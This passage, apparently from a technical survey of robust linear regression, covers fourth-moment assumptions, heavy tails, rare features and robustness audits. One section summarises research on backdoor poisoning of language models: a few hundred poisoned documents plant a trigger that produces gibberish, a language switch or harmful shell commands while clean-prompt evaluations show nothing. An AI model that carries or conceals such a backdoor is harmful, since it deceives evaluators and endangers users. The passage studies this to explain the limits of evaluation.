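If a single input x follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, its fourth moment C is infinite. When the noise has variance ξ, a clean gradient at distance δ from the true slope has variance ξ + (C − 1)δ². This is infinite everywhere except at the true slope, so the proof's bound on the gradient variance fails.

In a finite sample the gradient variance is finite, but it grows with n. The probability that |x| exceeds a large value u is about 0.42/u³, so the largest of n inputs is typically about 0.85n^(1/3). That input alone adds about 0.52n^(1/3) to the average of x⁴, which is about 5 when n is 1,000 and about 52 when n is a million.

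Because of this growth, a large enough clean sample exceeds a filter's fixed stopping level for any w other than w*. The filter then deletes the records with the largest inputs, which hold the most information about the slope. The argument that the filter removes at least as many planted points as clean ones no longer applies, because it requires the clean points alone to stay well below the level.

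Raising the level along with n does not fix the proof. The factor by which each step multiplies the bound on the squared error, previously Cε, is now of order εn^(1/3), so collecting more data makes the guarantee worse. With constants set to 1 and 1% contamination, the factor reaches 1 at a million records, and the steps no longer shrink the bound.

The estimator degrades much less than the bound. Suppose the data are clean and noiseless, and the filter removes the largest inputs until the average of x⁴ is 3, as for a normal input. Whatever the sample size, it deletes about 0.5% of the records, which account for 29% of the variance. The average gradient shrinks by the same 29%, so a step of size 1 covers 71% of the distance to the true slope instead of all of it, and the method converges more slowly. Sever is even safer on clean data, because it computes the gradients at the least-squares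 fit. At that fit, δ² is about ξ/n, so δ²n^(1/3) goes to zero.

Contaminated data also still determine the slope. Deleting the most extreme fraction ε of the records removes about 1.7ε^(1/3) of the variance. At ε = 1%, this is 36%, and the remaining records have a kurtosis of only 4.8. A proof could therefore treat the most extreme 1% of the clean records as corrupted and apply the fourth-moment argument to the rest. This works directly only for a single input, because in many dimensions the extreme records differ between directions.

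The failure becomes real as the degrees of freedom ν approach 2, because the lost share is of order ε^(1−2/ν) and so barely shrinks as the contamination ε falls. At ν = 2.1, reducing the contamination a hundredfold lowers the lost share by only about a fifth.

Heavy-tailed sampling is a milder problem when there is no adversary. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds for sparse regression when the inputs have slightly more than two moments and the noise slightly more than one. The paper splits the gradient into xxᵀ(w − w*) and −ex, where e is the noise. The first part dominates far from the solution, where the tails of the inputs determine how many records the method needs. The second dominates near the solution, where the tails of the noise determine the final accuracy. In logistic regression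 the factor multiplying x is bounded, so the term quadratic in x disappears and two moments of the inputs are enough.

### Rare features

If a feature is ±1 in a fraction p of the records and 0 in the rest, the fourth-moment constant C is 1/p. Once an adversary has overwritten all the records where the feature is nonzero, no algorithm can help.

Suppose a feature x is active, meaning nonzero, in a fraction p of the n records. If the adversary rewrites εn of these active records, it contaminates a fraction ε/p of the data that determine the feature's weight. With p = 1% and ε = 0.1%, one active record in ten is false, and the median of y/x over the active records is still close to the true weight if the noise is small. Once ε reaches 0.5%, as shown earlier, the data no longer determine the sign of the weight. At ε = 1%, the adversary can set x to 0 in every active record, which removes all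 evidence of the feature from the data.

The average error over all inputs understates the error on inputs where the feature is active. If the true weight is 1 and the learner reports 0, every prediction on those inputs is off by 1, but the root mean squared error over all inputs is √p, or 0.1.

Features with firing rates this low are common in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret neural networks. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes a standard version that keeps only the k largest features per input. In its example, with k = 64 and 8,192 features, the average feature can be active on at most 0.78% of inputs. If a feature switched between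 0 and 1 at that rate, its kurtosis would be about 126, so the sparsity that makes these features readable also makes C large.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar firing rates, measured over 128,000 held-out tokens from the third layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Features with no close match in a reference autoencoder had median rates of 0.8% to 1.0%, while features that both autoencoders shared had medians of 2.5% or more. For on/off features, the lower rates correspond to kurtoses of about 98 to 123, and rates of 2.5% or more correspond to kurtoses of at most about 38.

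Features that are almost always active cause the same problem, because once the mean is subtracted, a feature that is inactive in 1% of records is as rare as one that is active in 1%. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that typically 0.02% to 0.04% of an autoencoder's features are active on more than 90% of inputs, but in one case 10.18% were. Such features may not have high kurtosis if their size varies smoothly while they are active.

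### Products and powers

Analysts often add squares, cubes and products of the original inputs so that a linear model can fit a curved relation. Each new column counts as another input, so the fourth-moment condition must hold for it too. The mth power of an input has a finite fourth moment only if the input itself has a finite moment of order 4m, so a squared column requires a finite eighth moment and a cubed column a finite twelfth.

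If x is standard normal, the ratio E z⁴/(E z²)² is 105/9, or about 11.7, for z = x² and 10,395/225, or 46.2, for z = x³. Subtracting the mean of x² raises the first ratio to 15. The table compares the deletion bound √(Cε) with the actual loss when the adversary deletes the most damaging 1% of the records.

| Feature | Kurtosis | Bound on the lost share of variance | Actual lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
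| x | 3 | 17% | 8% |
| x² − 1 | 15 | 39% | 29% |
| x³ | 46.2 | 68% | 47% |
| x³ − 2.4x | 104 | none | 62% |

The last row matters whenever a model contains both x and x³, because C must cover every combination of columns. The two columns are strongly correlated, and their difference is small except at large |x|. These proofs therefore give about as weak a guarantee for a cubic model with a normally distributed input as for a feature that is active in 1% of records. At 1% contamination the bound guarantees nothing, although 38% of the variance in the direction of that difference remains.

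Quadratic models behave much better. If the inputs are jointly normal, no combination of linear terms, squares and pairwise products has a kurtosis above 15 after subtracting its mean. This is because rotating the inputs turns the centered combination into a sum of independent parts of the form λ(g² − 1) + bg, with g standard normal. Each part has a kurtosis of at most 15, so their sum does too.

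That reassurance depends on the tails of x. For Student's t with nine degrees of freedom, C is 4.2 for x but about 217 for x² after subtracting its mean. With eight degrees of freedom or fewer, x² has an infinite fourth moment. As with heavy tails in general, the proof then no longer applies, but the estimator may still work.

The kurtosis of a product of independent mean-zero features is the product of their kurtoses. The product of two fair ±1 coins is another fair ±1 coin, so its kurtosis is still 1. If two independent rare features are each active in 1% of records, their product is active in one record in 10,000 and has kurtosis C = 10,000. An adversary can then erase the interaction by changing 0.01% of the records, which would do little harm to either feature alone.

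Large language models contain product features by design. Many use SwiGLU, which multiplies one linear projection of its input by another that has passed through a smooth gate. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, identify SwiGLU as a source of extreme activations because its output grows with the square of its input. They also found that the weights of the two projections became steadily more aligned during training. If both projections equal the same normally distributed variable z, and z is typically large, the output is close to z² for positive z and to 0 for negative z, which gives the output a kurtosis of about 25.

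### Measured tails of learned features

People often fit linear models to the internal activations of a neural network, for instance to predict a property of the input. The activations are then the covariates, and C depends on how they vary across data. Papers on neural networks often report kurtosis, but many of them measure something other than this variation across data.

*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) defines kurtosis across the entries of a single activation vector. This kurtosis can be huge even when C is small. Suppose one entry of a 768-entry vector always equals 50 and the others are independent fair ±1 coins. The kurtosis across the entries is about 450. Subtracting the mean over the data removes the constant entry, and the remaining entries have a C below 3. Simon and colleagues found this pattern in several protein and vision models, where a few dimensions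 are large on every input and barely vary.

Their measurements of tails are closer to what is needed for C, since they projected activations onto random directions and examined the distribution across inputs. In ESM3, a protein model, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was close to 0 at layer 8 and 1.11 at layer 29. Over 100,000 samples, the largest projection at layer 29 was typically 8.0 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.3 for normal data. In the first two layers of another protein model, ESM2-650M, the excess kurtosis of individual dimensions was above 3. In most of the layers they examined, across language, vision, protein and genomic models, excess kurtosis was below about 0.3.

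These values are encouraging, but a random direction mixes many dimensions and is unlikely to be the one with the largest kurtosis. A single rare feature among thousands of dimensions would barely affect the kurtosis measured along random directions.

*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports far higher kurtosis in a fine-tuned transformer. On 64 validation samples, it was 9 at the embeddings, 41 at layer 2 and 271 at layer 11. The kurtosis of n numbers cannot exceed about n − 2, so 64 values could not give 271. The calculation must have pooled several tokens per sample, several dimensions, or both. If it pooled dimensions, differences in scale between them inflate the figure.

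The evidence is mixed on whether kurtosis rises with depth. In that transformer, it rose except at the final pooling layer, and Dong and colleagues also saw outliers accumulate in the last layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measured kurtosis for individual dimensions and for whole layers, and found higher values in early layers than in deep ones.

For gradients, researchers usually estimate a tail index α, which means that the probability of exceeding a large t falls off like t^(−α). Below α = 2, the variance is infinite. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, estimated it for two kinds of network:

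- For 20 small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they divided the 50,000 training images into batches of 500 and compared each batch's gradient with the overall average. The estimates were between about 1.12 and 1.25.
- For a language model with 287 million parameters, they used 8,192 token sequences in batches of 256. The estimates were near 2 for the attention matrices, but between about 1.18 and 1.27 for the matrices that project back down in the feed-forward layers.

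*Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports results consistent with an index of about 1.5 for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1.4 billion tokens.

An index below 2 does not show that the gradient of an individual record has infinite variance in any fixed direction, and Zhang and Lin call the index descriptive. Infinite variance would violate the bounded-variance condition of every gradient filter described earlier. Zhang and Lin pooled the coordinates of each matrix into one sample, and their estimator compares sums of many coordinates with single ones. If the coordinates have different scales, the estimate falls below 2 even when each coordinate is normally distributed. For their largest image-classifier matrices, scales that vary by a typical factor of 5.6 would be enough to give an estimate of 1.2.

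Heavy-tailed inputs can cause heavy-tailed gradients. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) uses a controlled benchmark in which only the input distribution changes, and making its tails heavier produces heavy-tailed gradient noise. It is still unclear how much of the effect in large networks comes from the data and how much from the architecture.

### Inputs that the clean data never contain

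The prediction-norm error is an average over clean inputs, so a bound on it can leave the learner's behaviour unrestricted on any kind of input that never occurs in the clean data.

Suppose a feature t is 0 in every clean record. Its variance is zero, so the relative fourth-moment condition holds in that direction for any C, as 0 ≤ C · 0. An adversary adds a single record with t = 1 and a response of 1,000. Least squares fits this record exactly through the weight on t and leaves the other weights unchanged. The prediction-norm error does not change, but the adversary controls the prediction for any later input with t = 1.

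One planted record is enough whether the clean sample has a thousand records or a billion, because no clean record conflicts with it. Sever does not detect it, since a record with zero residual has zero gradient. A filter on the inputs also misses it, because the variance along t is very small. Rescaling t to variance 1 would make the planted record stand out, but it would do the same to any genuine rare feature. Theorems about the weights themselves exclude this case by requiring a minimum variance in every direction.

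A backdoor in a language model works similarly. The attacker wants the model to behave in a particular way when a trigger phrase appears and normally otherwise. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues mentioned earlier, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers measured success by appending the trigger to 300 test prompts and checking the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in the successful attacks, and an increase of 50 is enough to degrade the text noticeably.

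In a second experiment, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The share of poisoned data varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack did not noticeably change the model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger or on prompts with a similar phrase. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

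The linear example suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Ordinary data hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding more ordinary data does little to counteract the attack. This explanation is an inference that the experiments did not test. A language model is also not a linear regression, and poisoning it took hundreds of examples, whereas the linear example needed only one.

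Averaging a model's results over ordinary inputs can miss a backdoor completely. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that learned from poisoned pretraining data to emit a harmful command after a trigger. In an evaluation on shell-command tasks, these models produced harmful commands on 0.0% of clean prompts after every stage of later training, for every model size and both poisoning methods.

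### Why the assumption cannot be tested on the data

Even a clean sample cannot establish that C is small. If each draw from a well-behaved distribution is replaced, with probability 1/(10n), by a draw from a distribution with an infinite fourth moment, C becomes infinite, but a sample of n records still has about a 90% chance of containing no replaced draws. The sample kurtosis cannot show that C is infinite, because it never exceeds about n. A sample can also miss a rare feature. If the feature is active in one record in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 records has about a 90% chance of containing no active record.

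An adversary can move the sample kurtosis in either direction. Among 1,000 fair ±1 inputs, for which C = 1, replacing a single value by 100 raises it from 1 to more than 800. The adversary can also hide a heavy tail by overwriting the extreme records with ordinary ones. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, C is infinite, but overwriting the most extreme 1% of records brings the sample kurtosis down to about 5. The bound on C therefore has to come from outside the contaminated data, for example from knowledge of how a sensor works or from a trusted sample, which has the limits just described.

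Some related properties can be checked. For example, Sever's guarantee depends on the largest variance of the gradients that remain after filtering, which is easy to compute. But this variance is also small if the filter has deleted the informative clean records. Diakonikolas and colleagues asked for a wider empirical study of the properties that make robust estimation possible on real data.

A robustness audit is a check that needs no moment assumption. For least squares, *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) frames it as finding how far the fit can move in a given direction when the worst possible k records are removed. If the sample contains at most k planted records, and removing up to k records never moves the fit by more than Δ, then the fit is within Δ of the fit to the surviving clean records alone, because the planted records are one of the sets the audit considers removing.

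The audit does not recover the records the adversary overwrote, so the distance from the surviving clean records to the truth still depends on C. It flags the earlier case with ten informative records in a thousand, because removing those ten leaves the slope undetermined. It also flags a genuine rare feature with at most k active records, and in that case the data cannot rule out an attack.

Exact audits are rarely feasible, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 records to remove from 1,000. Heuristics can find a small set whose removal reverses a conclusion, but if they find none, such a set may still exist. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) therefore emphasizes lower bounds on the number of removals needed, and gives algorithms that worked on a range of published regressions. For a single yes-or-no treatment variable, one of these algorithms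 runs in nearly linear time.

*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) shows that least squares barely moves when an adversary removes k of the n records, as long as k is a vanishing share of n. This result assumes that the records are independent, the inputs and responses are sub-Gaussian and the covariance matrix is well-conditioned. With d features, the removals do not worsen the order of the error while k is well below √(nd)/log n. If k is a fixed share of n, the fit does move. When an audit finds that a fit changes a lot after a few removals, this therefore points to heavy tails, dependent records or a badly conditioned covariance matrix.

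They applied this reasoning to two economic data sets in which earlier audits had reversed the sign of the main result by removing a few records. In a study of cash transfers, many of the influential records had responses 5 or 10 standard deviations above the mean, and some more than 20. In a study that used night-time lights, the influential records came from a few countries and years and were strongly correlated. With the Huber loss, reversing the sign took roughly two to six times as many removals in the first study and over 50% more in the second. They did not trace the fragility to the tails of the inputs in either study, so a failed audit does not by itself show that C is large.

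## Guarantees that need less than a fourth moment, or something else

Many heavy-tailed and rare features violate the fourth-moment condition, and nobody can confirm from contaminated data that it holds. Several results do not need the condition, but each gives up something else.

### Losses with bounded slope

Fourth moments enter least squares because the gradient is the input times the residual, and the residual also grows with the input. In classification, where the response y is +1 or −1, two common losses avoid this problem, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y⟨w, x⟩)). Both change by at most 1 when ⟨w, x⟩ changes by 1, so the gradient is x times a number between −1 and 1. The variance of the clean gradients in a direction v is therefore at most E⟨v, x⟩² at every w.

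In *Sever*, Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for both losses. They assume that the inputs have variance at most 1 in every direction and that few of them lie near any hyperplane, which is the anti-concentration condition. With about d/ε records, a polynomial-time algorithm comes within order ε^(1/4) of the lowest possible average loss, ignoring logarithms. Their regression theorem needs d⁵/ε² records. For d = 100 and ε = 1%, with constants set to 1, this guarantee needs 10,000 records and the regression theorem needs 10¹⁴. This guarantee needs fewer because the variance bound no longer depends on w, so the proof has to control only one matrix.

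The exponent 1/4 comes from balancing two sources of excess loss. If the weights have length at most r, the general guarantee for convex losses gives an excess loss of order √ε · r. The best weights may be longer than r, but shrinking them to length r raises the hinge loss only on correctly classified inputs within distance 1/r of the decision boundary, and by at most 1 on each. Anti-concentration limits the share of such inputs to order 1/r, so shrinking adds at most order 1/r to the average loss. The two terms, √ε · r and 1/r, are equal at r = ε^(−1/4), where both are ε^(1/4).

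This bound is weak. With constants set to 1, it is 0.32 at 1% contamination, while w = 0, which ignores the inputs, has a hinge loss of 1 and a logistic loss of 0.69. For the bound to reach 0.05, contamination would have to fall to about six records in a million. Sever did much better in an experiment with 500 normally distributed features and up to 3% outliers. Its classification error was at most 9.05% under the worst of 56 attacks per contamination level, compared with 5.8% on clean data. Removing the records with the largest loss instead gave an error above 30% at 1.5% contamination.

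The anti-concentration condition also excludes rare features, since a feature that is 0 in 99% of records puts 99% of the inputs exactly on a hyperplane. A user who knows a limit r on the length of the weights can drop the condition and use the bound √ε · r. But this bound is too loose to ensure that a rare feature's weight has the right sign. If a feature is ±1 in 1% of records and 0 in the rest, giving its weight the wrong sign changes the average hinge loss by at most 0.02r, well within the bound of 0.1r at 1% contamination.

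### Absolute errors

For regression, Klivans and colleagues similarly report that a bounded condition number of the covariance matrix can replace hypercontractivity if the learner minimises the average absolute error |y − ⟨w, x⟩| instead of the squared error. Plain least absolute deviations is not enough, because a single leverage point can determine the fit, so the learner has to search over corrected versions of the data.

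To see why second moments suffice, let D₁ be the clean distribution and D₂ a distribution within 2ε of it that the learner has found. The average absolute error of w under D₁ is at most its average under D₂ plus the contribution of the part that the two distributions do not share. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that contribution is at most

√(2ε) · √(E₁(y − ⟨w, x⟩)²) ≤ √(2ε) · (√(E₁y²) + σ‖w‖),

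where σ² is the largest variance of the inputs in any direction. With squared errors, the same step would have required fourth moments.

The condition number κ enters through the length of w. The learner does not know the covariance matrix, so it can limit only ‖w‖. If the predictions of w have root mean square m, ‖w‖ can be as large as m divided by the smallest standard deviation of the inputs in any direction, so σ‖w‖ can be as large as √κ · m.

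This does not contradict the proof that bounded variance is insufficient, because average absolute error is a more lenient measure than root mean squared error. In the pair of distributions used in that proof, always predicting 0 has a root mean squared error of 1 but an average absolute error of √ε, or 0.1 at 1% contamination. Changing the measure does not make the predictions on the informative records any more accurate. The bound also scales with the size of the responses instead of the noise, so it does not go to zero when the noise does.

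### Logistic regression with a heavy-tailed irrelevant input

The gradient can be unbounded even when the slope is bounded, because the slope is multiplied by x. Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) give an example with two inputs, U and V. Only U affects the label, so the true weight on V is 0. V is heavy-tailed and has only a finite variance.

One robust method splits the records into blocks, computes the average loss of each block, and takes a gradient step using the block with the median loss. At the true weights the loss does not depend on V, so V does not affect which block is chosen. Suppose there are nine blocks of 100 records, V is independent of U, and one record has V = 1,000. That record's block is the median block with probability 1/9. If the factor multiplying V is 0.5 for that record, the record adds 5 to its block's gradient for V, which would otherwise be a few hundredths.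 Zhou and colleagues instead take the median of the nine block gradients separately for each coordinate, so one extreme block has almost no effect.

Their two-stage method builds on this for problems where only m of the d weights are nonzero. After every step, it keeps the largest weights, a fixed number of order m, and sets the rest to 0.

1. The first stage uses half of the data again in each of about log n steps. The current weights depend on these data, so the proof has to cover every sparse weight vector at once, which takes about m log d blocks.
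2. The second stage starts near the solution and takes about log m steps, each with a fresh batch from the other half. Here about log d blocks are enough.

Splitting the whole sample into a fresh batch for each step would leave n/log n records per step, whereas the two-stage method leaves n/log m for each of the steps that determine the final accuracy.

For logistic regression, the method needs about m² log d records, and its error is of order √(m log m log d / n). The theorem assumes finite second moments and an average loss that stays curved in every sparse direction. The curvature condition excludes some of the distributions that a fourth-moment bound would exclude, because the logistic loss is nearly flat where |⟨w, x⟩| is large. For example, if x is ±10 in 1% of records and 0 otherwise, the curvature at w = 1 is only 0.0045% of the variance of x, compared with 25% at w = 0. Zhou and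 colleagues verify the curvature condition for a multivariate t distribution.

The method for linear regression assumes only slightly more than two bounded moments, but it needs a larger sample than it would with four. Ignoring constants and the size of the moments, it needs m² log d records with four bounded moments, m^2.5 log d with three and m^6.5 log d with 2.2. For m = 20, the factors multiplying log d are 400, about 1,800 and about 290 million. A lower bound shows that no method can estimate the gradient in all sparse directions with a better dependence on the number of moments. Regression itself may need fewer records, since a learner may not need the gradient in all of those directions.

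They tested the two-stage method on 524 cancer cell lines, using the expression of 697 genes as inputs to predict each line's response to the drug Linifanib. The kurtosis exceeded 3 for 84% of the inputs and 10 for 14%. Over 100 random splits, the method tended to predict better than its competitors, although the error distributions partly overlapped.

The theorems do not cover contamination. A single planted record can spoil a block, so at 1% contamination most blocks are guaranteed to stay clean only if each holds fewer than 50 records. The error in each coordinate is then of order √ε regardless of sample size, and over m coordinates it can add up to √(mε).

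### Down-weighting large inputs

An older remedy is to limit the input's factor in the gradient as well as the residual's. In the five-point example, the Huber slope after planting (10, −5000) was −499.94. Capping the input's factor at 2 as well limits the planted point's contribution to the gradient to at most 2 and gives a slope of 0.8, however negative the planted response is. This argument doesn't require any bounded moment of the inputs, but the remaining points must still contain enough information about the slope.

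In many dimensions, the cap has to apply to the length of the input, which is typically √d when the covariance is the identity. Planted records can then shift the average by about γε√d, where γ is the cap on the residual. As in mean estimation, the shift grows with √d, and filters are designed to avoid this growth.

Down-weighting introduces no bias if the linear model is correct, the noise averages to zero at every x, and the weights depend only on x. The weighted noise then still averages to zero, so down-weighting only loses information. Deleting the largest 1% of inputs loses little information when the inputs are normally distributed, but it loses all the information about the coefficient of a feature that is active only in that 1% of records.

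If the relation is curved, the weights change what the fit estimates. Suppose y = x³ and x is standard normal. The best slope is 3 over all inputs, but 1.83 after deleting the inputs beyond ±2. Each slope is correct for the inputs it was fitted to, so a user who wants good predictions on all inputs needs the slope of 3.

Shrinking an input without changing its response causes bias even when the linear model is exact, because the response is then too large for the shrunken input. If x is standard normal and y = x, replacing every input beyond ±2 by ±2 raises the fitted slope from 1 to 1.04, and a limit of ±1 raises it to 1.32. Multiplying x and y by the same factor avoids this bias because it is equivalent to down-weighting the record.

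Shrinking the data introduces bias, and bounding that bias requires an assumption about how much of the distribution lies in the tail. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the shrinkage method for sparse linear regression still assumes bounded fourth moments of both inputs and noise, even though it truncates the data. On the cancer data, their two-stage method had its clearest advantage over the shrinkage method.

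### Corrupted responses with clean inputs

If the adversary can change only the responses, large inputs are worth keeping, and the best estimator may discard the small ones. The April 2026 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues on adaptive contamination derives this for normal inputs when each response is corrupted with probability ε.

With a single input, their estimator applies median regression, another name for least absolute deviations, to the records with |x| ≥ t. If n(t) records remain, the error is of order

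(σ/t) · (1/√n(t) + ε).

A larger t reduces the effect of contamination but leaves fewer records. With a million records and 10% contamination, the paper's choice is t = 2.15, which keeps about 32,000 records. With constants set to 1, the error is 0.05σ, compared with 0.10σ when all the records are used.

With d inputs, the best possible error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)), where e is the base of the natural logarithm. Halving the second term requires raising nε²/d to the fourth power, which in the example with a million records would take 10¹⁸ records. For inputs with a Laplace distribution, the square root around the logarithm disappears. These rates contradict an earlier lower bound, according to which clean inputs bring no improvement. Diakonikolas and colleagues traced the mistake to a construction that also changed the distribution of the inputs.

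Selecting records by length does not work in high dimensions, because nearly all normal inputs have length close to √d. The paper therefore modifies regression depth, the quantity that Gao's estimator maximises, so that for each direction v it counts only the records with |⟨v, x⟩| ≥ t. Maximising this depth requires a search over all directions.

With unlimited computation, the number of records needed to reach an error δσ with δ below ε grows only in proportion to d, but a fast algorithm probably cannot match this. A statistical-query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that they correspond to about d^(cε²/δ²) records, for some constant c. The same barrier applies to low-degree polynomial tests. The practical benefit of clean inputs is that ordinary median regression, a simple method that can be solved as a linear program, achieves an error of σ(√(d/n)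 + ε).

The improvement also depends on the contamination being spread evenly over the inputs. If the adversary may corrupt large inputs more often while keeping the average rate at ε, the best possible error returns to order σ(√(d/n) + ε). Spreading the contamination evenly also protects rare features. If each response is corrupt with probability 1%, about 1% of the records in which a rare feature is active are corrupt, whereas an adversary who can choose the records may rewrite all of them.

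### Small-ball conditions

Small-ball methods replace moment bounds by a lower bound on how often a projection is large. The condition is that, for fixed numbers a and b and every direction v,

P(|⟨v, x⟩| ≥ a · √(E⟨v, x⟩²)) ≥ b.

The small-ball condition requires that, in every direction, the input is at least *a* standard deviations from zero with probability at least *b*. A bounded fourth moment implies this condition. If the fourth moment in each direction is at most *C* times the squared variance, the Paley–Zygmund inequality with *a* = 1/2 gives *b* = 9/(16*C*), which is 19% for *C* = 3. Many heavy-tailed inputs also satisfy the condition. For example, Student's t with three degrees of freedom has an infinite fourth moment, but 45% of the inputs are at least half a standard deviation from zero.

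*Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues, 2026) uses the condition to analyse least absolute deviations on clean data. If a weight vector's predictions are off by r in root mean square, they are off by at least r/2 on a fixed share of the records. When r is much larger than the average size of the noise, the noise on most of these records is below r/4, so the residuals there are at least r/4. The average absolute residual is then higher than at the true weights, so the minimiser must be closer to them. The argument needs no upper bound on large inputs, because they can only make wrong weights fit worse.

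Tajdini and colleagues list two estimators for noise with finite variance, one by Lugosi and Mendelson and one by Oliveira and Resende. Both achieve the best possible error on clean data under small-ball or similar conditions, but neither has a fast algorithm.

A small-ball condition also gives some protection when the adversary can forge inputs, because the earlier argument for bounded noise still applies. Suppose the noise exceeds τ in absolute value on a fraction η of the clean records, and the learner picks any w that fits all but a fraction ε + η of the observed records to within τ. If 2ε + 2η < b, the prediction-norm error is at most 2τ/a.

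For inputs from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, normal noise with standard deviation σ and 1% contamination, this bound is about 5σ. The bound is crude and does not go to zero as ε does, and finding such a w may require an exhaustive search, but it covers inputs for which C is infinite. It does not help with a feature active in 1% of records, because b is then at most 1% and the condition fails once ε reaches 0.5%.

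### Noise without a variance

Tajdini and colleagues' main result relaxes the assumption on the noise and keeps the one on the inputs. At every x, the noise e has mean zero and the average of |e|^α is at most ν for some α between 1 and 2, so the noise may have infinite variance. The records are independent and uncontaminated. The method turns any regression algorithm that works for noise with finite variance into one that works under this weaker assumption.

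1. Fit least absolute deviations on several blocks of records, and keep the fit with the smallest median loss on separate validation blocks.
2. Compute the residuals of a fresh block under the current weights, and choose a cutoff that only a small share of them exceed.
3. On another block, set every residual above the cutoff to 0.
4. Run the finite-variance algorithm on these residuals to estimate the remaining error in the weights, add the result to the current weights, and repeat from step 2 about log n times.

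The user does not need to know α, ν or the covariance matrix. With probability 1 − τ, where τ is now the failure probability, the prediction-norm error is at most of order

ν^(1/α) · ((d + log(1/τ))/n)^((α−1)/α),

once n is large enough. The paper proves a matching lower bound. With α = 1.5, 100 features and a million records, the expression is about 0.05ν^(1/α), ignoring τ. Robustly estimating one coordinate at a time would give about 0.1ν^(1/α).

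The proof uses fourth moments in steps 1 and 3. In step 1, they give the small-ball condition. In step 3, setting a residual to 0 also removes that record's information about the error in the weights, and bounding the resulting bias requires moments of the inputs up to order 2α. Fourth moments are enough for every α up to 2, so the method can adapt to an unknown α. Whether a weaker condition would give the same error is an open problem.

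C may grow with the dimension, but the required sample size grows with C. With a finite-variance algorithm that El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu published in 2024, the sample size includes a factor of C³ at α = 1.5 and C^6.5 at α = 1.1. For C = 100, these factors are 10⁶ and 10¹³. That algorithm is also slow, and a polynomial-time alternative requires certifiable moment bounds.

The same paper gives a prediction guarantee with no condition on the inputs. It requires the average of |y|^α at every x, not just the same average for the noise, to be at most ν. The error has the same form as before, except that d is multiplied by log(n/d). As with absolute errors, the bound scales with the responses, so it does not vanish when the noise does.

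### Exact recovery from clean data

Without noise or contamination, linear regression needs no moment assumption. El Hanchi and Erdogdu proved in 2023 that the learner then recovers the weights exactly from a number of records proportional to d, with a constant that depends on the distribution of the inputs.

The weights are determined once the sample contains d linearly independent inputs. Let p be the smallest probability, over all directions v, that ⟨v, x⟩ is nonzero. This probability is positive unless the inputs all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. While the inputs seen so far span fewer than d dimensions, some direction is orthogonal to all of them, and the next input has a nonzero projection on it with probability at least p. Each new dimension therefore takes at most 1/p records on average, and all d take at most d/p. For example, a feature active in 1% of records takes 100 records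 on average to appear.

No fixed sample size works for every distribution, because the probability p that a feature is active can be arbitrarily small. A feature active in one of every n records on average is absent from a sample of n records about 37% of the time, and the sample then gives no information about its weight. Collecting more records solves this problem on clean data but not under contamination, because the number of records the adversary can rewrite grows in proportion to the sample size.

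With unlimited data and computation, a learner can recover the weights from contaminated but noiseless records if ε < p/2. For inputs with a continuous density, such as the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, p is 1, so the learner can tolerate any contamination below one half. A bound on C guarantees only that p is at least 1/C. In the noiseless case, a learner facing contamination therefore needs to know that the inputs have a nonzero component in every direction often enough, and bounded fourth moments are one way to ensure this.

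### Assumptions and guarantees compared

The table omits constants. Except for the hinge and logistic losses, its entries are for regression unless otherwise noted. Errors are in prediction norm except where noted, and κ is the condition number.

| Approach | Assumed of the inputs | What may be corrupt | Order of the error | What is given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, filtered gradients | 4 moments, well-conditioned | inputs and responses | √ε · σ | heavy tails and rare features |
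| Hinge or logistic loss, filtered gradients | 2 moments, anti-concentration | inputs and labels | ε^(1/4), in the loss | any guarantee for the weights |
| Absolute error, search over corrected data | 2 moments, bounded κ | inputs and responses | √(κε) times the size of the responses, in absolute error | control of rare large errors |
| Block medians, sparse logistic regression | 2 moments, curvature | nothing | √(m log m log d / n), in the weights | protection from an adversary |
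| Capped inputs and residuals | enough spread after capping | inputs and responses | γε√d | accuracy in high dimensions |
| Median regression | normal | responses, evenly | σ(√(d/n) + ε) | protection from forged inputs |
| Depth using large projections | normal | responses, evenly | σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)) | a fast algorithm |
| Search under a small-ball condition | projections often large | inputs and responses | a multiple of the noise | an error that shrinks with ε |
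| Pruned residuals | 4 moments | nothing | ν^(1/α)(d/n)^((α−1)/α) | protection from an adversary |
| Exact recovery without noise | not confined to a subspace | nothing | 0 | a sample size valid for all inputs |
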